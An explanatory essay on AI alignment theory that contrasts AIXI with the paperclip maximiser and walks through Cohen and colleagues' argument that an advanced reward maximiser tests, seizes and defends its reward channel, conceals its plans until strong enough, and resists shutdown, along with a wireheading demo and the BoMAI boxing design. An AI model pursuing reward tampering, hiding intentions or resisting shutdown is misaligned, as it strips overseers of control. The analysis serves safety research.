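# How to specify an AI agent that cares about the real world: AIXI's reward button and the paperclip maximiser

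## The two agents and the question between them

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-making agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. The definition fits on one line, but no physical computer could run it. AIXI acts only to maximise the total reward it receives, where "reward" means a number that arrives as part of its input. The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is that as many paperclips as possible exist. It is much better known than AIXI, but it has no accepted formula.

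People who argue about advanced AI use both AIXI and the paperclip maximiser as examples of a powerful optimiser with no interest in human welfare, and it is easy to confuse the two. But AIXI maximises a reward that it receives as part of its input, while a paperclip maximiser is supposed to maximise the number of paperclips in the outside world, whether or not it ever observes them. How would one define an agent with that second kind of goal as exactly as Hutter defined AIXI?

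### Actions, inputs and goals

In Hutter's (2003) *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent and its environment, which is everything else, interact in cycles. In cycle $k$, the agent outputs an action, then the environment returns an input. The action may depend on the whole history of actions and inputs, and the input may depend on that history plus the latest action. Hutter pictures the agent and environment as two computers joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one, the environment writes inputs on the other, and neither can read the other's working memory.

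So far the set-up is symmetrical, and the labels "agent" and "environment" could be swapped. Hutter breaks the symmetry by splitting each input to the agent into an ordinary observation $o_k$ (camera pixels, say) and a reward $r_k$, a single real number. He does this because humans will eventually sit on the environment's side of the tapes and want to tell the agent what is good and bad, not the other way round.

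The agent's task is to maximise the sum of its rewards over its lifetime. If it knew exactly how the environment responds to every action, it could compare every course of action and take the best, and Hutter remarks that this assumption makes the problem trivial. An agent that is unsure has to choose by expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action. For example, a one in five chance of getting 10, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 2, so it is better than getting 1 for certain. For AIXI, the utility of an outcome is the sum of the rewards in it.

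An agent's final goal is whatever its utility function scores. An instrumental goal is anything the agent pursues because it helps with the final one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, gives the example of an agent that wants to save the world and spends much of its time making money. Making money is harmless as an instrumental goal here, but if the agent creates a helper whose only final goal is money, the helper may propose plans that earn a great deal and destroy the world in the process.

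AIXI's only final goal is to maximise the sum of its rewards. A trainer could give it one unit of reward per paperclip, and it would then make paperclips, perhaps in enormous numbers. Making paperclips would still be only an instrumental goal, and AIXI would stop as soon as it found an easier way to get the same reward.

### The universal prior

An expected value needs probabilities, and AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment. Hutter takes the probabilities from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which dates from the 1960s. Feed a universal computer $U$ (one that can run any program) with random coin flips in place of a program, and ask how likely its output is to begin with a particular string $x$. That probability is the universal prior:

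$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, because the coin has to land the right way once more. A string of a million zeros gets a large share of the probability because it has a very short program, while a million bits of noise get almost none because they have no program much shorter than the noise. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program for $x$. That program contributes $2^{-K(x)}$ to the sum, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$.

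This is a formal version of Occam's razor, except that it keeps longer explanations that still fit the data. Solomonoff proved that if the data come from some computable probability distribution $\mu$, the expected squared error of the predictions, summed over all time, stays below roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$. Because this total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors shrink toward zero, and they shrink sooner if $\mu$ is simple. The values of $\xi$ add up to slightly less than 1, so it is a "semimeasure" and not quite a probability.

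Hutter extends prediction to action by letting the programs read the agent's actions. A hypothesis about the environment is now a program $q$ that takes a sequence of actions and returns a sequence of inputs to the agent, again with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$.

### AIXI's equation

Write $a$ for actions and $e$ for inputs, so that each $e_k$ consists of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. (Hutter's 2003 text has $y$ and $x$; the letters here are the ones now usual.) In cycle $k$, with the history up to that point fixed, AIXI takes the action

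$$a_k^{*} = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\bigl(r_k+\dots+r_m\bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It reads most easily from the right.

- The last sum collects every program $q$ that, when it reads the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, puts out exactly the inputs $e_1$ to $e_m$. This includes the inputs that AIXI has already received, so any program that got the past wrong has dropped out. The total weight of the survivors measures how probable this particular future is.
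- The bracket is the utility: the rewards from now until the final cycle $m$, which Hutter calls the horizon.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. Each $\sum_e$ averages over the inputs that might arrive, and each $\max_a$ assumes that AIXI will pick its best action once it has seen them.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front picks out the immediate action that starts the best plan. AIXI takes it, receives an input, and does the whole calculation again.

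Suppose, for example, that only two programs still fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and a single cycle remains. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 10 for right, then the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 2 for right. AIXI goes right, even though the program that favours going right has a probability of only 0.2.

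The environment appears in the equation only as a program $q$, and $q$ enters only through its length and the inputs it produces. If two programs have the same length and return the same inputs for every sequence of actions, the equation treats them identically, even if one computes a universe with a trillion paperclips and the other a universe with none. AIXI adds up the reward, which is one component of the input, so events inside $q$ can change the total only if they affect the input.

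Hutter also gives an equivalent form of the rule, his equation (20), which compares complete policies instead of single actions. Apart from the horizon, he considers the remaining choices, such as which universal computer to use, unimportant.

AIXI is incomputable because no program can carry out its sum over all programs exactly. Hutter calls this the theory's major drawback. He constructs a cut-down version, AIXI$tl$, that considers only programs up to length $l$ that run for at most time $t$ per cycle, but its running time grows in proportion to $t\cdot 2^l$, which is impractical for any interesting $l$. Hutter proves that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one. He also expects AIXI to be "universally optimal" in a stronger sense, but he argues for this rather than proving it. He shows that no agent of this universal kind can always catch up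 with an agent that knew its environment from the start.

AIXI is a useful ideal. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of a physics course, which is unrealistic, but anyone who cannot picture it will not get far with harder cases. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say AIXI was meant as a formal gold standard for general intelligence. They also examine one of its best-known oddities, that it reasons as though it were outside its environment.

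### The paperclip maximiser

The paperclip example dates from the early 2000s and comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the safety of advanced AI, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom used it in a 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* made it widely known. The goal is deliberately dull. Nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, so the example isolates what happens when an agent competently pursues a goal that leaves people out.

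On the usual account, a paperclip maximiser would be bad for people. It would build factories, and then better factories. It would try to stop anyone from switching it off, because fewer paperclips would exist if it were off. It would gather energy and raw material without limit, including human bodies, since leaving people alive would mean fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a short version of this argument when the two debated AI risk, and Caplan (2016) reprints it with his replies. In Yudkowsky's wording, a paperclip maximiser "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use.

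Two general theses underlie the story. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so a very capable system need not be kind. Caplan accepted that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of Yudkowsky's formulation too full of jargon to judge. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2020 paper that proposes an algorithm as an exception to this thesis, roughly states it as the claim that a generally intelligent machine would by default seek power, including power over people.

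All of this is an argument in words. The obvious way to turn it into a formula is to copy the shape of expected utility and put paperclips where AIXI has reward:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\,N(w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible history of the world, $N(w)$ is the number of paperclips in it, and $P(w\mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent does $a$. These symbols still need precise definitions. The formula doesn't specify whether $w$ describes the world in terms of objects, atoms, quantum fields or something else. Defining $N$ requires a rule for finding the paperclips in a description written in those terms. Computing $P(w\mid a)$ requires the agent to predict how the world will go depending on what it does, when the agent is itself a machine in that world, made of usable metal. The verbal story takes for granted an agent that can count paperclips in the world and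 foresee its own effect on the count. Human readers can do both well enough to follow the story, which is probably why the missing definitions are so easy to overlook.

More computing power would not fill this gap. Hutter makes a similar point about AI in general. He says that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because it is already hard to say exactly what the driving problem is. AIXI is his proposal for specifying the AI problem, and it succeeds by leaving $w$ out, since everything AIXI needs to evaluate is on its input tape.

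### The 2012 exchange

The contrast became clear in an argument about whether advanced AI could be a tool rather than an agent. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his objections, which the discussion post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes, yet has no utility that it seeks to maximise. It displays a route, and the user decides what to do with it. He suggested that advanced AI might work the same way.

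Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, answered that a tool AI sounds simple in English but is very hard to specify formally. He described a safety researcher's skill as looking at actual equations and seeing what a system that obeyed them would do. For example, he wrote that someone who reads Hutter's equations for AIXI properly notices that the agent will try to gain control of its reward channel.

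Karnofsky took up the example in the comments because it was precise enough to discuss. He proposed a program that would compute the best policy by Hutter's equation (20) and print it in readable form. The program would also answer questions, such as how the policy would affect a given thing, but it would contain no code for carrying the policy out. People would inspect the answers, adjust the program until the policies looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means.

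Yudkowsky replied that the equation cannot express the question about effects. AIXI's predictions are a sum over a vast range of programs, and we know only that each program ends by predicting the next piece of sense data. Internally, one might model the universe as atoms, another as quantum fields or a cellular automaton. The framework does not fix an ontology, a set of things and properties that every hypothesis must use to describe the world. Equation (20) is therefore a utility function over sense data, with reward as a special case. A designer could easily swap in another function of the sense data, and AIXI would maximise that. But, Yudkowsky wrote, "We can't get it to optimize a quality of the external universe."

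Yudkowsky then posed the missing piece as an unsolved problem, in the simplest setting he could find. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead, in which a fixed rule decides every cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears, shifted one step diagonally, every four ticks. The physics of this universe takes two lines to write down, and a glider is much easier to define than a paperclip. Yudkowsky asked for a specification, with unlimited computing power allowed, of an agent that would behave as if it wanted gliders to exist. The designer may not tell the agent in advance that the world is a Life grid. The agent must consider as wide a range of hypotheses as AIXI does, and still aim at gliders rather than at some pattern on its sensors.

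Another commenter in the thread divided the task into three cases, based on how much the designers know. If they know the true rules of their universe, they can simply define gliders for the machine. If they know only that they live in some cellular automaton, they can ask for the smallest travelling pattern that its rules allow, and give the machine a sensor good enough to work out the rules. If they know only what it looks like to see a glider, they have a problem, because the machine can influence what anyone sees. A later post, *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, gives an explicit utility function for a "glider maximizer" that lives in the Game of Life, based on the number of gliders at each moment within the region the agent can affect. The post then addresses the harder problem of "releasing" that agent, so that it no longer dogmatically assumes it is in the Game of Life.

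Karnofsky was not persuaded that this mattered much. Google Maps also has limited inputs and an internal model that he could not read, yet it makes good predictions about real roads, and its interface lets people check them. Programmers have often solved such problems by trial and improvement. Yudkowsky granted that AIXI's difficulties need not apply to every design. He concluded only that people have to look much harder at an equation before believing that it does what they want. He also thought that a route planner was too simple to provide much evidence about general intelligence.

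Another commenter drew a more radical conclusion from the glider challenge and suggested looking for an impossibility proof. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which revises its probabilities exactly as the evidence requires, holds every possible model and weights each by its probability. The most correct way of acting under uncertainty may therefore make it impossible to care about any real-world goal. The commenter also took a jab at the institute's arguments. The only powerful design anyone had specified in full turned out to be indifferent to human life but, unlike a paperclip maximiser, it had no goal in the world. The commenter thought that people whose reasoning had made that result look very unlikely ought to trust their methods less.

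The commenter also found the problem more interesting for an agent with less computing power than its universe contains. Someone replied that computing power had little to do with it. An agent with less of it considers fewer ontologies, but the number may still be large, and nobody can fix the list in advance when physicists discovered quantum fields so recently. The commenter then conceded that limited computing power is a slight argument for the risk, because an agent that cannot simulate everything down to the quarks must keep models at several levels of detail and be able to move between them, and one of those levels might well contain paperclips.

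Yudkowsky and the commenter disagree about whether the gap in the theory can be filled. On Yudkowsky's view, freely varying hypotheses can be connected to a fixed object in the world, but nobody has yet written down how. The commenter suggests that there may be no such connection, at least for an ideal reasoner, in which case any real paperclip maximiser would have its goal because of its limitations. Neither had a proof in 2012.

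### Four things to specify

We can work out from the exchange what a definition of a paperclip maximiser would have to contain, whoever is right. *Embedded Agency* lists several of the same difficulties among the open problems for any agent that is part of the world it is trying to change.

1. The domain of the goal. A utility function needs something to assign numbers to. For AIXI that is a sequence of inputs. For a paperclip maximiser it has to be something that includes the unobserved world, such as a state of the environment or the program that computes it.
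2. The identification of the goal's object. The agent learns its own model of the world, in whatever terms predict best, and the specification has to pick out the paperclips in that model. It also has to keep picking them out when the agent replaces its physics with a better one.
3. The place of the agent. A paperclip maximiser runs on hardware that occupies space, uses power and can break. To predict its effect on the number of paperclips it needs a model in which its own computation is one of the things that happen, and in which "if I did this instead" still has a meaning.
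4. The stability of the goal. An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build a more capable successor, can also change what it maximises. The verbal story assumes that the machine which has dismantled the planet still wants what the machine in the factory wanted, and a specification has to give a reason why it would.

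## Why a reward maximiser takes control of its reward button

A trainer wants an apricot on a plate and presses a reward button whenever the agent puts one there. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, uses this example to show why a reward button stops working as an agent gets more capable. The trainer meant the agent to get the reward only by putting an apricot on the plate, but a capable agent can also get it by rewiring the button's connection to its input or taking over the reward channel altogether.

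Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that a careful reader of AIXI's equation would notice that the agent takes control of its reward channel. But the equation shows only that AIXI prefers more reward to less, not that it would realise its reward is whatever comes through that channel, or that seizing the channel would be worth the effort. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) try to fill in those steps in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Michael Cohen, the first author, later explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

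### Two explanations of the same rewards

The argument starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. Designers will never have such a box, but assuming one removes the problem of judging outcomes. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions change the number.

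Cohen told Hear This Idea that we can't yet simply tell an agent to make the world better, because its program works with actions and observations, and nobody has a convincing way to turn an English sentence into a rule for choosing actions. He doesn't think this is impossible, but until someone does it, some physical system has to carry the information about the goal to the agent.

At least two hypotheses then explain the rewards the agent has received:

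- The box hypothesis: reward equals the number on the box. Cohen calls this the distal model.
- The camera hypothesis: reward equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls this the proximal model.

As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both predict every past reward perfectly. AIXI treats them as two programs that fit the same history, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths.

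The agent could test the two hypotheses with a sheet of paper. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because the software reads whatever the camera records, and this rules out the box hypothesis. No similar experiment could rule out the camera hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent". It may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied its trainers, and every reward it receives will be consistent with that.

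The trainers could try to teach the difference by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a second button to signal that these readings don't count. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis would again fit all the data with one more clause: reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the second button. This makes the program a little longer. He would like someone to study whether designers could add enough clauses to make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider.

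### When a test is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step under either hypothesis, for a total of 60. Tampering takes 5 steps, which earn no reward. Each later step earns 1 if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if the box hypothesis is true. The agent can also spend one step on the paper test, without reward, and then use the result to choose between honest work and tampering.

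| Plan | If the box hypothesis is true | If the camera hypothesis is true | Expected total at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Tamper at once | 0 | 95 | 47.5 |
| Test for one step, then take the better course | 59.4 | 94 | 76.7 |

Tampering at once is the worst of the three plans, because half the time it yields no reward. Testing first gives up at most one step's reward and makes tampering safe. AIXI's equation lets every later action depend on the inputs before it, so "test, then decide" is already among the plans it compares, and AIXI needs no extra curiosity to find it.

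Testing can be the better choice even when the camera hypothesis is unlikely. If $p$ is the probability of that hypothesis, testing is worth $94p + 59.4(1-p)$, which exceeds 60 once $p$ is above about 1.7%. Under the universal prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's weight. The agent should therefore test if the camera program is at most five bits longer than the box program, and otherwise keep working. With a million steps ahead instead of 100, it should test even if the camera program is 19 bits longer.

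A short horizon favours honest work over testing. At even odds and the same reward rates, an agent with 17 steps left should test, but with only 16 left it does better to work honestly throughout.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues don't claim that every agent trained by reward will behave like this. Their argument rests on six assumptions.

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does. These include hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
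2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs what a piece of information is worth against what it costs.
3. It has no large built-in bias towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is possible and cheap.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules an achievement out, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. The achievement that matters here is lasting control of the reward channel.
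6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if the game can be won.

With the first four, the agent tests its reward channel and adopts the camera hypothesis. The other two let it act on what it has learned even when people try to stop it.

Cohen acknowledges that the third assumption fails for some agents. A program that has only ever seen chessboards can explain its rewards by "I am rewarded for winning". The rival explanation has to include a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records the result, which makes it so much longer that a rational agent would never use a move to test it. Cohen expects a general-purpose agent to be different, because an agent that does useful work in the real world has to model cameras and computers anyway. The camera hypothesis then takes only a few more bits to describe.

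He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, but he had to make it pessimistic on purpose, so that it plans for bad outcomes when it is unsure. The fourth assumption may not hold for agents that care only about the next few rewards, since a test takes up a larger share of the time they care about. Cohen and colleagues discuss five remedies: short horizons, risk aversion, imitation of humans, inverse reinforcement learning (where the agent infers a goal from human behaviour), and quantilization (where the agent picks at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one). They have concerns about all five.

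The sixth assumption seems hard to dispute if "sufficiently advanced" means advanced enough to win, but it is then open to dispute whether anyone will build such an agent. Cohen told Hear This Idea that it could plausibly take another 80 years, though he thought that long a wait unlikely. For systems trained by current methods, the most serious objection is the one Alex Turner and others have made to the first assumption, discussed below.

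### Why the agent defends the channel

An agent that has covered the camera with a piece of paper gets full reward until somebody removes the paper. Suppose that after each step there is a probability $q$ that it loses the channel for good. Over $n$ steps, the expected number of rewarded steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}(1-q)^t=\frac{1-(1-q)^n}{q}$$

Over 1,000 steps with a 1% risk per step, the agent's expected total reward is about 100. Cutting the risk to 0.1% raises it to about 632, and cutting it to 0.01% raises it to about 952. The reward per step is the same in all three cases, so the whole gain comes from the lower risk. The gain is large enough to justify many steps of work that earn no reward. If the channel were safe in the meantime, the agent could spend 894 of its 1,000 steps cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% and still expect slightly more total reward than if it had left the risk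 at 1%.

The gains from further protection shrink as the risk falls, but they never reach zero. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the agent could seal off its surroundings and then stop, and Cohen asked what it would do about a comet. Raising the probability of full reward for the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ is an improvement, so the agent takes the actions that achieve it. People feel that using up energy is bad in itself, but a sum of rewards doesn't include that feeling, and it isn't clear how a designer would add it.

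Cohen accepts that it would be much easier for the agent to hack itself, by writing the maximum value into the memory cell that holds its reward, but this would not be enough. The operators would notice and switch the machine off the next day, and the agent can predict this. Changing the memory cell could be part of an optimal plan only if the plan also stopped people from changing it back. Erasing its memory of past low rewards would gain the agent nothing, since no hypothesis that fits its history implies that forgetting increases reward.

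The memory cell shows that the channel has many parts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines the reward function, the code that turns information about the world into the number the agent maximises. An agent could rewrite that code. If people train the code with their feedback, the agent could also influence the feedback. The paper describes a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. It adds that humans easily see how such exploits raise reward, so there is no principled reason an advanced learning system couldn't too.

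In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function. The agent scores each plan with its current reward function, so rewriting the function doesn't raise a plan's score. This remedy is partial, because the agent can still feed false information to an unaltered reward function.

Cohen thinks other advanced AIs could not guard the channel if they too are long-term planners that maximise reward. The guards would seize their own channels if they could, so a more capable agent could offer to secure full reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He also expects two equally capable agents to cooperate, since a single comet defence would protect both their channels. If the designers instead gave one agent the goal of thwarting the other, he thinks the balance would last only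 until one of them gained some advantage. All of this assumes that the agents can trust each other's offers, which is less obvious than Cohen suggests.

### What it does after it has the button

People who accept everything so far still disagree about what the agent does next. Online discussions of AIXI have produced three main answers.

The mildest possibility is that the agent presses the button and does nothing else. It would have no reason to do more if every plan that includes pressing the button were equally likely to keep the reward coming, because no plan can get more than the maximum reward per step. But even a small difference in risk can matter a lot over a long horizon, as the calculation above shows. AIXI's behaviour also depends on whether it can represent the fact that its own hardware might break, which is a separate problem.

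Others think a reward maximiser would leave for somewhere in deep space where nobody would look for it. An agent that wants only to press a button needs the button, a power supply and whatever part of itself does the pressing, and it could discard the rest. On this view, a reward maximiser is less dangerous than a paperclip maximiser, which has a use for every atom it can reach.

In the most alarming scenario, the agent removes every threat before settling down to press the button. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might try to take the button. An agent that controls more resources can also keep pressing for longer before the energy runs out. But fighting is risky too. Suppose the agent has a probability $x$ of losing the button if it leaves quietly and $y$ if it goes to war. If both options allow the same number of button presses, it should leave whenever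 $x$ is smaller than $y$. Those who expect it to fight think $y$ would be close to zero, because humans would be slow and stupid by comparison.

Some participants add that a faster clock, which needs more energy, would allow more rewarded moments before the universe runs down. Whether this matters depends on how the designer defined total reward. AIXI adds up rewards until a fixed cycle $m$, so if each reward is at most 1, no plan can yield more total reward than the number of cycles left. Running faster would not raise that limit, only shorten the time in which something could go wrong. So to the extent that AIXI seeks resources, it does so to reduce risk.

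Cohen's view is closest to the third answer, but it doesn't require anyone to attack. The agent puts all the energy it can get into protecting its channel, while people want some of that energy to grow food. He also thinks that weaker agents would give no warning. An agent that couldn't win would expect people to shut it down for trying, so it would keep working honestly. This holds only if the agent judges its own strength correctly. An agent that overestimated its strength would try too early, which would warn its operators.

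The arithmetic counts against the first answer for any agent that understands it could lose the button. The choice between the other two depends on $x$ and $y$, and nobody has good estimates of either.

### A demonstration in a gridworld

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small, computable variants of AIXI that run in a web browser. Most of its experiments take place in a gridworld, a maze of square tiles in which one tile is a dispenser that gives reward some of the time. The agent assigns a probability to each possible dispenser location and updates these probabilities as it moves around. It chooses its moves by sampling possible futures up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

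For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once the agent steps on it, the sensors always report a reward of about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, instead of the real reward. The agent planned 6 steps ahead and at first searched for the dispenser. As soon as the tile came within 6 steps, it abandoned the search and went straight to the tile. After that, every action gave the same reward, and the agent stopped trying to do anything useful. Aslanides comments that wireheading is almost by definition the most rational thing for a reward maximiser to do.

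The demonstration covers only the end of Cohen's argument. The agent headed for the tile before ever standing on it, so its model must already have included what the tile does. It didn't have to think of the camera hypothesis or run a test. Nobody in the maze tries to switch it off, so it has nothing to defend. The demonstration does confirm that a planner with an accurate model of a tampering opportunity uses that opportunity without any special motive, and that a short planning horizon prevents this only until the opportunity comes within that horizon.

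### The boxed agent

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter design a reward maximiser that would have no reason to seek power outside its room. BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Time is divided into episodes with a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximises only the reward of the current episode. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends.

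The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the operator has left. By then, the agent has received all the reward it cares about. Even if it knew how to seize a power station next week, it would have no reason to, because doing so couldn't raise this episode's total reward.

The agent learns its own model of the world and could learn the wrong one. If it came to believe that its reward depends on what somebody later writes into a memory cell, events outside the room would seem to matter to its reward. The paper calls a model benign, roughly, if nothing the agent causes outside the room can affect the current episode's reward. The guarantee concerns whether the agent ends up using a benign model.

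At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the single most probable model given its history. Its prior penalises models that need a lot of memory, and a parameter $\beta$ sets how severe the penalty is, with values near zero the most severe. The proof combines three claims:

- The chosen model eventually predicts accurately for the actions the agent really takes.
- With a severe enough penalty, the chosen model very probably ends up using no more memory than the true model $\mu$.
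- Any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more memory than $\mu$.

If all three hold, a model that is not benign can't keep being chosen. Writing $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ for the model in episode $i$, the result is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\bigl[\,\exists i_0\ \forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\,\bigr]=1$$

The third claim, which the paper calls the Space Requirements Assumption, is that a model of the room plus the outside world takes more memory than a model of the room alone. As evidence, the paper reports that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the above-median performers on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning programs. This is thin support for a claim about every accurate model of the real world, and the paper offers it only as a proof of concept. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a follow-up by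 the same three researchers, adds the condition that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm. The proof assumes this, as any result in computer science does, but an agent of this kind might attempt such tampering. The room also has to stay sealed until the episode ends.

The result applies in the limit, after enough episodes. For earlier episodes, the paper argues informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. A human mentor takes over in some episodes and could teach the agent this repeatedly.

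Even in the limit, the agent still tries to get high reward from the operator, so it has an incentive to offer solutions that are convincing but may not be correct. The paper suggests asking it in later episodes for the best argument against a proposal, so that the operators become better judges. The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless it gets its reward. But it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

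Like AIXI, BoMAI can't be run in practice. It also has no real-world goal, since the design works by making the agent indifferent to everything beyond the door. It could advise on how to make paperclips, but it wouldn't care whether anyone made them.

### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

AIXI maximises reward because Hutter wrote a sum of rewards into its equation. Most systems trained with reward have no such equation inside them. A training algorithm adjusts their parameters so that whatever led to reward becomes more likely. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that nothing in this process requires the finished system to want reward, or even to have a concept of it.

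One of the hosts of Hear This Idea explained this by comparing dog training with dog breeding. A dog trained with treats may come to love treats and raid the cupboard for them. If a breeder instead picks the best performer from each litter and breeds from it, the later dogs do the trick very well without knowing about the selection. If training by reward works more like breeding, an agent rewarded for making paperclips might just want to make paperclips, or might want something else that went along with reward during training.

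Cohen's main reply describes an agent that plays a series of new video games, 50 times each. In the first few rounds of a game, it can't know what counts as success, so it has to watch the score, form a theory of what raises it, and act on that theory. An agent that does this well treats an observation as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen doesn't mind whether anyone says the agent "wants" the score. He also asks whether a system could really collect reward far better than any person in all sorts of settings without trying to.

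Critics answer that an agent can understand where reward comes from and still decline to pursue it. A monk may know that a drug would feel better than any meditation, yet refuse it because it would change what he cares about. Cohen has replied that the argument applies to any agent that corrects its idea of success to match the rewards it observes and then pursues success, whatever its ultimate motive. This seems right for an agent that keeps learning from rewards while it works, but the argument has much less force for a system whose training is over. As Cohen noted in the interview, users of ChatGPT have no way to enter rewards as they go, and a system that receives no reward while it works has no reward channel to investigate.

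The two sides also disagree about how to interpret human behaviour. Humans learn partly from reward signals in the brain, yet most don't devote their lives to stimulating those signals directly, which looks like evidence for Turner. Cohen argues that evolution built many human desires directly into the brain, so humans are not pure reward learners and are weak evidence about machines that are. His critics say he misread them, because their own account of the brain includes reward circuits fixed by the genome.

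The views differ less in practice than the argument suggests, because the trainer loses control of the button under either one. Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes in his essay, expects that an AI would probably want control over its reward button even if it didn't care about reward, so that nobody could use the button to change its values. After taking control, that agent would leave the button alone, while Cohen's agent would hold it down.

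Experiments with trained agents can help to settle this only if they separate the two explanations. An agent that learned to tamper during training would fit Turner's account as well as Cohen's, because tampering would bring reward and training strengthens whatever came before the reward. A sharper test would train a model where tampering is impossible, then offer it a way to raise its recorded reward without doing the task, and make sure that it understands the offer. The test would also need a comparison model with the same knowledge but no training by reward. If the reward-trained model took the offer much more often than the comparison model, that would favour Cohen's account, and if it ignored the offer and carried on with the task, that would favour Turner's.

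AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that announced its programme in July 2026, studies variants of AIXI, including cautious ones based on Cohen's work. It hopes that arguments for the safety of these variants will carry over to agents built from language models. Its founders believe that agents which keep learning over long horizons become more like AIXI as they become more powerful, though they say the claim needs more rigour and are unsure how close the resemblance would become. Sceptics point out that AIXI takes reward as given, whereas developers use reward to tell a system what they want. Developers now mostly train a model on large amounts of text and then apply reward in short episodes, over a channel that is fairly hard to tamper with. They have a practical reason to keep doing so, because a system that ignored what the reward was meant to convey would be of little use.

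## Whether AIXI protects its own existence

An agent can protect its reward channel without protecting itself. The button, the wire and the camera all affect AIXI's input, so AIXI can learn what happens when someone cuts the wire, and it has reason to prevent that. But it might barricade the room with the button in it and then take apart the processor that computes its actions to get metal for the barricade. Whether it would do this depends on whether it can learn that its choices come from that processor.

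### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who thought the mind was separate from the physical world. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Rob Bensinger describes the same feature as a barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross. This dualism enters AIXI's definition in two places.

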